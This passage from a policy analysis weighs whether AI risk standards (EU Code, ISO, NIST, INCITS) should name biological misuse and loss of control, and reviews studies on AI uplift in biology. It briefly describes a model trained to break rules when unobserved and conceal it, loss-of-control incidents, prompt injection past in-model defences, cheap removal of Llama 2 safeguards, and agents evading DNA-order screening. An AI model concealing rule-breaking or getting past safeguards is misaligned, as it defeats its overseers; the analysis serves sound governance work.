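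The critics disputed all of this. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the other laws apply mostly to finished systems and large platforms, so they would miss many harms that begin in the model. It also cited research showing that larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, which suggests that discrimination can grow with capability. The joint letter noted that only one of the company frameworks the drafters relied on set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with documented bias and harmful content. If the EU designated it as a systemic risk, its developer could sign the Code without addressing either problem.

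Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested, writing to the Commission that the draft made mandatory duties "entirely voluntary". Fortune (2025) reported their letter alongside increased lobbying by American AI companies. Twelve digital industry associations were also dissatisfied, calling the draft an encouraging but insufficient step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

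The final Code abolished the optional list but did not return discrimination to the compulsory one. Providers must now consider discrimination when they compile their list of candidate risks, but they may still conclude that it is not a systemic risk, because the final text still requires such a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, a test the critics disliked. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. That is too generous, since four risks still have a guaranteed place, and they want a future revision to add discrimination to the appendix. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators who had protested, welcomed the result as a compromise. Unlike discrimination, labour harms were not on the compulsory list in any version, and the nearest example in the final text is "economic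 security".

None of this shows that naming a catastrophic risk reduces companies' work on ordinary ones. The gaps in the company frameworks are suggestive, but a company can handle bias under a different policy with a different team. The dispute does show that a place on the compulsory list matters in practice, because the third draft required providers to define tiers and say which level they would find unacceptable for the four selected risks alone.

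In the ISO case, proponents can fairly reply that naming the two risks would not push anything out. Privacy, fairness and transparency already have their own objectives in the 2024 outline, while biological misuse shares one with phishing. Some proponents also raise ordinary harms. Murray and colleagues at GovAI asked NIST to add labour automation in the same submission that asked for loss of control. Equal entries in an annex would avoid the objection about crowding out other harms, which applies to a ranked list that makes catastrophic risks compulsory and the rest optional, or to a standard that gives the two risks pages of guidance and bias a paragraph.

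### Weapons, governments and secrets

A further objection is that biological weapons are a matter for governments, though no published author seems to have made this case against a general AI standard. Governments have intelligence on who is trying to obtain a pathogen, and they can license laboratories and prosecute offenders. A software company lacks that information and those powers. SC 42 also has members from dozens of countries, some of them rivals, and it writes documents that anyone can buy. If the guidance explained which steps in making a weapon are hardest and where a model helps most, an attacker could use it as a plan, and a detailed description of a filter might help someone get round it.

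The first half of this argument does not account for how governments already divide this work with companies. American, European and Californian texts all give companies a role in addressing CBRN risks, presumably because the company that runs a chat assistant can see a novice's conversation with it and a government usually cannot. Companies can get some of the knowledge they lack by involving national security professionals, as NIST advises.

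The danger of informing an attacker is more serious, but drafters can limit it. The second draft of the Code told providers to describe their safeguards in as much detail as possible "without undermining their effectiveness". It also encouraged them to publish their safety documents, with redactions where publication would increase the risk. An ISO standard could similarly tell developers to have qualified biologists test the model, and leave the test questions and the names of the pathogens to a restricted document.

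The words "biological misuse" in an annex teach an attacker nothing, and neither does advice to test a model, monitor accounts and limit access. The objection is a reason for a committee to keep technical detail out of a category with its own controls, and to be wary of publishing a threshold so exact that an attacker could learn which requests fall just below it. It barely applies to loss of control. The closest parallel is that a published test for deceptive behaviour could lose its value by ending up in the training data, since developers train models on public text.

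### Slow committees and contested values

The main evidence on whether consensus bodies can handle such questions comes from Roberts and Ziosi at Oxford. They studied standards for fairness in large language models, a subject chosen because it is complex but relatively mature. They conducted 50 semi-structured interviews about existing AI standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and whether other institutions could fill the gaps better. They sought out very different participants, including staff of rival consortia and people who adopt standards in government and business, to avoid hearing only from people with a stake in ISO's success.

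The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make models fairer, and they respected the standards bodies' procedures. But they described four obstacles. Two are low uptake and uneven participation, and the other two matter more for this objection.

Standards bodies have to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but fairness is partly a moral and legal question. For example, an interviewee said that a standard following the American "four-fifths rule" would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. The rule treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. One ISO/IEC report deals with the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which makes agreement easier but leaves out the question of what is fair.

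The other obstacle is that ISO projects are slow, taking 18 to 36 months. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Including more people can slow it further, because new members reopen questions that the others had nearly settled. Many existing methods for reducing bias also do not transfer easily to a model that writes text, because they were designed for systems that sort people into categories.

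Roberts and Ziosi considered faster procedures, including Technical Specifications like the one SC 42 is writing. They concluded that these would still be slower than industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, and might weaken the consensus that gives ISO its authority. They prefer a division of labour in which ISO writes general process standards and its partners write the detailed tests. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, repeats much of this, but it cites the Oxford study for these points, so it is not independent support.

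Some of the study's findings apply to these two risks better than others. Its case study covered fairness, not biological misuse or loss of control, and Roberts and Ziosi say it was not designed to generalise to all areas of advanced AI. Slowness is probably a bigger problem for the two catastrophic risks, because methods for assessing them are less mature. Even if published on schedule, ISO/IEC TS 25568 would appear 33 months after SAC first proposed it. The EU's experts wrote their chapter in nine months and still asked for a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

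Disagreement about values is a milder problem here, at least at first. Delegates may disagree about what fairness requires, but all are likely to want to prevent an outbreak, and it is hard to think of a country where doing so would be illegal. Values matter again when a committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable or how much legitimate biology it is willing to obstruct. The final Code addresses this second trade-off by encouraging developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". For loss of control, a committee would have to decide how much independence a useful system may have, and a logistics firm and a trade union might give very different answers.

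Supporters of naming can also point out that ISO could borrow agreed text from the Code, which is quicker than writing its own. The Code's chairs offered their chapter as a starting point for global standards. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker calls the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies close to the state of the art. However, SC 42's members outside Europe may see no reason to accept European wording.

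Slow consensus is a decisive objection to an ISO threshold for either risk, because the number could be obsolete before the ballot closed. It is also a strong reason to leave test protocols out of the document, but names and definitions go out of date much more slowly. Ziosi, who co-wrote the study, was also a vice-chair for the Code, which reflects this distinction by naming both risks and leaving the choice of tests largely to providers. SC 42 could similarly name the risks, specify who must assess them, and refer users to AI safety institutes for current methods. The committee's links with those institutes appeared weak at the time of the study, so it would have to build them first.

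## Naming only biological misuse, or writing a separate standard

Besides naming both risks or neither, SC 42 could name only biological misuse, as NIST did in its profile for generative AI. Or it could keep the general guidance as it is and leave both risks to a separate standard for frontier developers.

### Biological misuse without loss of control

Few people have argued at length for naming only biological misuse, but at least one large developer has taken that approach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assess the frameworks of twelve companies and quote one, evidently Meta's, that concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons and sets "theoretical risks" aside. Industry practice allowed this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025),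 every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

One reason for the distinction is that people can recognise a biological attack. It has a pathogen, an attacker and victims, and such attacks have happened before. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts CBRN and cyber threats, which have historical precedents, with autonomous behaviour, which it calls "entirely novel" and says lacks established methods of assessment.

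The law also treats the two risks differently. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw their acquisition by terrorists. A delegate proposing an entry on biological misuse is therefore not asking any government to adopt a new policy. No comparable treaty covers loss of control, and no court can prosecute a model. But the Convention binds states, so it gives software companies no guidance.

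Biosecurity also has specialists who have spent decades deciding which experiments need extra oversight, and a committee could ask them to write the entry on biological misuse. One group of these specialists has already explained what it would want.

### What biosecurity specialists asked NIST for

In June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has worked on biosecurity for 25 years, commented on NIST's draft profile. Its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* welcomed the entry on CBRN but objected to the heading, "CBRN Information", as both too broad and too narrow.

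The Center considered the draft's wording too broad because it would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature as well as in weapons programmes. The phrase "dangerous biological materials" could also cover a reagent that gives one person a severe allergic reaction. The Center also considered the wording too narrow because some of the most worrying systems do more than provide information, such as a robotic laboratory that could build a pathogen from scratch or a model that tutors a novice through practical laboratory problems.

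The Center proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, meaning AI capabilities that could enable society-wide harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. It also wanted separate entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, because the measures against them differ. For instance, AI tools for designing biological agents were advancing quickly, while radiological and nuclear design tools were not.

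Since organisations have limited resources, the Center advised them to start with two dangers. A model might make it much easier to revive viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens that could start a pandemic. The Center also complained that the draft's actions on CBRN dealt with removing information from training data, and asked for measures during training, at deployment and afterwards.

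NIST added "Capabilities" to the heading, but it kept "Information" and left the four kinds of weapon together. An ISO committee could follow the advice more closely with an entry such as "capabilities that could substantially help someone to create, acquire or release a biological agent able to cause harm on a societal scale". Requiring harm on a societal scale excludes the allergic reactions, but it is unclear whether the entry would cover an attack like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people but also disrupted the US postal service.

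### Reasons that concern drafting, not danger

The arguments from precedent, law and expertise show that an entry on biological misuse is easier to write, but not that loss of control is less dangerous. As with the maturity objection, the lack of assessment methods is a reason not to prescribe a test, but the standard can still name the risk. Calling loss of control "theoretical" is also out of date. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) refers to "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months".

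A committee could still exclude loss of control through its criteria. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, advise drafters of a frontier standard to state how they decide which risks are in scope, and suggest plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy as possible criteria. Loss of control is hard to measure. But if the committee required measurability, it would be excluding the risk partly because it is hard to manage.

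Naming only biological misuse also faces a practical obstacle. The 2024 outline of ISO/IEC TS 25568 gives "uncontrollable model autonomy" its own line and mentions CBRN only as an example, so the committee would have to delete that line and add one for biological misuse.

### A standard for the companies at the frontier

The case for a separate standard is that a few companies create most of the danger and employ most of the people who can measure it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, limits its rules to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" for this reason.

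The technical argument is about how well anyone can specify a model's risks in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) use the example of software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Its inputs and outputs are tightly limited, so a tester knows what to check. Nobody can draw up a similar list for a general-purpose model. The Forum thinks such models need special treatment for risks with four features:

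- the model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines
- the harm could be severe and large in scale
- there is a credible route to it
- it could happen at once or be impossible to reverse

Wrong tax advice from a chat assistant fails most of these tests, while help with a pandemic pathogen could meet all four.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues add that companies' own frameworks contain concrete thresholds, but often without explaining the choice or connecting it to likelihood and severity. ISO's general standards require such explanations but are abstract. A new standard could combine concrete thresholds with these explanations.

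On 16 June 2026, ANSI announced a US project to write a separate standard, INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited US committee for information-technology standards. The framework will cover the whole risk-management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The announcement gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of the risks. It does not mention loss of control, although it quotes Rohit Israni, chair of the INCITS AI committee, referring to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems".

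Anyone from industry, government, academia or civil society can take part. The Frontier Model Forum is closely involved. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to moderate a July panel on it with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The agenda, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes a "newly approved framework" that draws on leading developers' published processes. ANSI had invited people to help develop the framework only six weeks earlier, so the approval was probably for the project, not a finished text.

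ANSI's account of the day, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), gives no date for a draft. The speakers discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling, which traces the steps from a model to a disaster, could substitute for data that does not exist yet. They also discussed how to write a standard abstract enough to last.

Auditors may create demand for a US standard for frontier AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. A US standard would be an obvious text for the auditors to use.

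SC 42 has its own project at an even earlier stage. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that models AI risks, leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). India's standards body, BIS, describes a preliminary work item as a study that may lead to a proposal for a new standard, so as of May 2026 the project had not reached the stage where ISO/IEC TS 25568 began in 2024. The project's title is the main public clue to its scope, and "applications" suggests a broader text than one for frontier developers. Gealy also co-edits the European risk-management standard, prEN 18228, and edits an ISO/IEC document on testing language models, so the three texts may turn out to be compatible.

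### Who can reduce each risk

Whether a standard for developers is enough depends on what everyone else in the supply chain can do. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on its own data. An integrator builds a model into a product, and a deployer runs the product. One company can have all three roles, as the logistics firm whose model manages its servers does.

| Party | Against biological misuse | Against loss of control |
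|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Leave hazardous data out of training; have biologists test the model; train it to refuse; decide whether to release the weights | Test for deception and resistance to shutdown; secure the weights; restrict the model's access inside the company |
| Fine-tuner | Check the new training data; repeat the safety tests afterwards | Check that the training does not reward hidden rule-breaking; repeat the safety tests afterwards |
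| Integrator | Limit the databases, design tools and laboratory equipment the model can reach | Give the model few permissions, and enforce them outside the model |
| Deployer | Check customers' identities; monitor accounts; block and report suspicious ones | Watch the logs; keep a separate means of shutdown and rehearse using it |
| User | Report dangerous answers, if honest | Withhold passwords and permissions; stop the task if the model misbehaves |

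Developers have the most powerful measures against biological misuse, because a model that never learned how to grow a pathogen cannot easily help users do it. Deployers can monitor individual accounts, and Microsoft wants wider use of risk-based identity checks on customers.

Releasing a model's weights removes most of these later protections and lets users undo some of the developer's earlier work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites MIT researchers who spent $200 on computing to remove a Llama 2 model's safeguards against virology questions, including those from users who announced a plan to release a bioweapon. Users can also add back data that the developer left out. The developers of Evo, a biological design model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it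 further on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are common tools in gene therapy and the work was not malicious, but it showed how easily a third party can restore excluded data. The developer's decision before release therefore matters most for an open model, yet Table 2 of the ISO outline does not list the developer under malicious use.

Loss of control gives deployers and integrators a much bigger role, because an agent acts through the accounts and tools they give it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a summary of responses to a NIST consultation, reports that the Frontier Model Forum and several security companies want at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. They worried mainly about attackers hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Some respondents cited attacks that got past defences inside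 the model more than 90% of the time. A fixed limit also helps when nobody is attacking, as with the logistics firm, because it applies regardless of what the model learned in training.

However, deployers can do nothing about a model that escapes before it is released. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development.

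When a model's weights can be downloaded, the operator has almost all the control over a running system. One advantage is that a firm that owns the machine can log everything and shut the system down. But the developer cannot withdraw a faulty version or cut off a copy that has spread to someone else's servers.

### Would a separate standard leave people out?

A separate standard for frontier developers would leave out two important groups. The first is people who fine-tune models in good faith. Suppose a university team takes a downloadable model, trains it on virology papers to help with vaccine research, and publishes the new weights. No standard will restrain a terrorist, but this team would probably follow good advice if it had any. The separate standard would not apply to the team, and in the general guidance it would find only an instruction to consider "CBRN info".

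The other group is companies that run agents. The logistics firm does not develop frontier models, but it chose the training that taught its model to break rules when unobserved. The Frontier Model Forum told NIST that some risks depend on context and that testers can assess them meaningfully only in the finished application. Microsoft, which develops its own models and sells other companies' models, also wants the wider industry to help prevent misuse and keep humans in control.

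Guidance for agents may come from elsewhere. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST is promoting industry-led agent standards, and speakers at ANSI's July event favoured a coordinated set of standards over a single new framework. So far, discussion has mostly covered attackers, identity and permissions. Guidance on these topics would help the logistics firm limit the damage, but not notice that its training rewards concealment. Existing international standards do not fill the gap, since *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds agent-specific gaps in SC 42's standards too.

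If "frontier" means the most advanced systems of the day, a model drops out of scope once better ones appear, even though it can still help a novice as much as before. Drafters can avoid this by defining the scope by dangerous capabilities instead of rank, but the baseline for measuring added risk can create a related problem. Suppose each new model is allowed to raise a novice's chance of success by up to three percentage points over whatever is already available. Four models in a row could each add three points and pass, raising the chance by twelve points in total. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as unsettled.

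A bare "see also" in the general standard would not bring in the missing groups. The university team would read that the frontier standard applies to developers of the most advanced models, and stop reading. SC 42 may also finish before there is anything to refer to, because neither the US framework nor Gealy's project has a public draft.

A useful cross-reference would have to state who should follow it and why. It might tell anyone who fine-tunes a capable model to check whether the training has made the model better at helping with biological weapons, and anyone who lets a model act on other systems to check that people can still stop it. Both should ask the developer for its test results. This would solve most of the problem, but only because it names the two risks in the general standard. A separate standard can cover the thresholds and the difficult testing, but other companies would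 still need to learn from the general standard that the risks may concern them.

In 2025, the Forum itself advised NIST to adopt a similar arrangement, with separate guidance on advanced models in an appendix to a general testing standard. The guidance would add to established standards rather than replace them. An appendix to ISO/IEC TS 25568 would reach everyone who reads the specification, but each revision would have to go through SC 42.

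### Which countries should write it

A separate standard could have different authors from the general one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI with the help of their AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test models. It rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly the group could write and revise a standard), legitimacy and technical expertise.

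| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suited to, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, among them the US, the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terminology |

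The Seoul group would be quick because its members are few and broadly agree, but China and others might reject the result as a rich countries' project. Talks between the US and China would include the two leading AI powers but exclude most other countries and probably civil society. American suspicion of China's role in standards could also prevent the talks. SC 42 scores low on expertise because national standards bodies are generalists who depend on outside advice, which companies could dominate. The paper suggests that safety institutes advise their national delegations to counter this.

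These ratings are informed judgements, and they assume that governments would give the institutes a larger role in standards. The UK has moved some way in that direction. Its AI Security Institute plans to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

INCITS 594202x has a narrower base than any of the three groups because it is one country's project, with strong industry backing. It may be quick and expert, but other countries have little reason to accept its thresholds as their own. The paper's remedy for the Seoul group would work here too: write the standard in a small group, then submit it to SC 42. The Frontier Model Forum recommended the same route for NIST's testing standard.

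The groups can also work in parallel, and the two risks may need different groups. Countries that distrust each other will not share detailed tests for biological weapons, so those tests belong in a small group. An AI system that has copied itself abroad is a problem for whichever country it reaches, so a plan for responding to loss of control is a more promising subject for the US and China. Both groups would still need common definitions, and SC 42 is the best placed of the three to agree on them.

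## How strong the evidence of biological misuse risk is

An entry on biological misuse is worth including in a standard only if AI can really help people do dangerous biology. Researchers have studied novices in a laboratory, given models written tests, graded mock attack plans and surveyed specialists, with mixed results. In the laboratory, novices gained little from mid-2025 models. But models now outscore most biologists on written tests, and they make novices several times more accurate at biology tasks done on a computer.

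### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report a trial that comes close to the case of the novice with a chat assistant. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, all with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques, to two arms. The 76 people in the internet arm could search the web and watch videos but not use AI. The 77 in the model arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals probably do not explain the result.

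The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no teacher or protocol. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The other two tasks were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

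| Outcome | Model arm | Internet arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated by pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

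The researchers had chosen the first row as their main outcome in advance, and it shows no significant difference. But so few people finished in either arm that this is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. The interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, and it runs from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. The rate they observed was much lower, and they calculate that this gave the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

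The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People in the model arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis estimates an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task. However, the researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The significant result for cell culture is one of many comparisons, and it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed more than four sessions, which weakens the protection of random assignment.

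The trial is good evidence that the chat models of mid-2025 could not turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist within a couple of months. About 95% of the people who had access to them failed. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed, such as finding the materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project.

In other ways, the trial may understate the danger. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using the models. Two in five people in the model arm never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, and both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial also provides no evidence about skilled users, because it excluded anyone with real laboratory experience.

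### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

Many biologists attribute results like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. If they are right, better models will not change much, because a chatbot cannot do the lab work. But if the failures came from bad advice, the result will stop holding as models improve.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to answer the question in their paper's title, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, and at RAND, a US research institute. They closely examined the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 before any bench work. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so a model should be good at it.

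The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method to join them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did. Their success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started with the right pieces.

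If good advice had brought all 60 people to the bench with the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able, and the others might have done worse even with perfect advice. On this rough estimate, both explanations are partly right, because correct advice could have doubled the success rate, but lack of skill would still have stopped about 35 of the 60.

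Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They say future trials with more advanced models could find more uplift, though nobody has yet published one of comparable size. Their colleagues at SecureBio go further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet arm learned to grow cells unaided, which Hong's team had expected to be difficult.

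Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and dealt with some equipment failures. The AutoDNA work did not measure how much such a laboratory would help a novice.

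### Expert scores on screen

Models do far better on knowledge tests, where nobody has to carry out their advice. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work. The expert baseline was 21.6% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat every human expert on each of the knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

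Recent progress on these tests has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor on the virology test but did worse on the tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. SecureBio's scores exclude questions a model refuses to answer, so they measure what the model knows rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

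*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three practical tasks that require both biology and programming: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Every agent tested outperformed the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, code from one of OpenAI's smaller 2025 models ran on a real robot and assembled the intended DNA. This is more worrying than a high exam score, because a robot can follow code without tacit knowledge.

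*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, is the closest counterpart to the laboratory trial. Like the trial, it compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, but it used eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on some tasks they beat experts.

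A ratio like this can be hard to interpret. Someone who goes from 5 right answers in 100 to 21 has made the same fourfold gain as someone who goes from 20 to 83, but only the second has become reliable. Even so, the whole interval lies above 2.62, the top of the range for a typical laboratory task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reasonably concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

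Hong and colleagues suggest why high test scores did not carry over to laboratory work. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts matter, how to ask about them or when an answer is wrong. These problems should be smaller for people with some training. According to the review, users with a basic university education in biology should benefit more than novices, and specialists should gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

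### Attack plans on paper

Some studies go further than knowledge tests but stop short of laboratory work. They ask people to write a plan for a biological attack and have specialists grade it. In an early study, RAND assigned 15 teams to work with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (P = 0.64). The models used in the study dated from the summer of 2023.

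*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The study had three groups. One planned with a search engine and without the model, one used the model from the start, and one planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much a model helps in making a new plan and in improving an existing one. Reviewers who did not know which group each plan came from scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

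The reviewers judged some of the model's instructions to be as good as an expert's. Yet the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. Although this finding comes from a developer testing an AI model before release, it is a reason for caution about the examination scores, because good instructions led to no confirmed improvement in the biological plans.

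Reflection, another AI developer, ran a similar test before releasing its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices planned better with Beam than with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

The clearest positive result from a planning exercise is in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. Like the examination scores, this is a result on paper. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, which is a serious gap because they have fewer steps left to fail at.

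### What specialists expected

Specialists have estimated the risk to be well above zero. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a team of leading virologists on the virology test. Most expected that to take until after 2030, but models had already done it by the time the institute published the survey.

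The laboratory trial gives some idea of how far to trust these opinions. Before the results came in, specialists and forecasters with good track records expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, predicting that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the model arm would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors says the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The author also warns that trials may understate what people can do with AI outside a study, and says developers can no longer use biology tests to rule out danger, because this worked only while models scored below experts.

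Biological misuse belongs on a list of risks even if the specialists' estimate is far too high. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of 100,000 deaths means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the specialists overestimated that rise by a factor of ten, it would still mean 120 more.

### People who have already tried

In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report that included attempts to misuse its models for biology. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, counts five biological cases. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts.

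David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, takes the report as evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he also stresses that Anthropic detected and disrupted each attempt. But Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart, so some of these people may have had legitimate aims. A company can also count only the attempts it notices on its own service, so its count leaves out anyone running a downloaded model at home.

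The cases Anthropic reported involved researchers, but the published laboratory trials have tested only novices. A standard that described the danger only as help for untrained people would leave out such researchers.

Panjabi argues that the barrier to watch is turning a design into a physical pathogen, which still requires synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi proposes three warning signs, each of which should trigger a response agreed in advance. The first is a person without advanced training using AI to solve an experimental problem that used to need an expert. The second is a dangerous AI-generated sequence being ordered from a DNA supplier or used in an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The Massachusetts trial tested for something close to this third sign and did not find it in 2025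 models.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers have had to decide what to do before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic has two thresholds, one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

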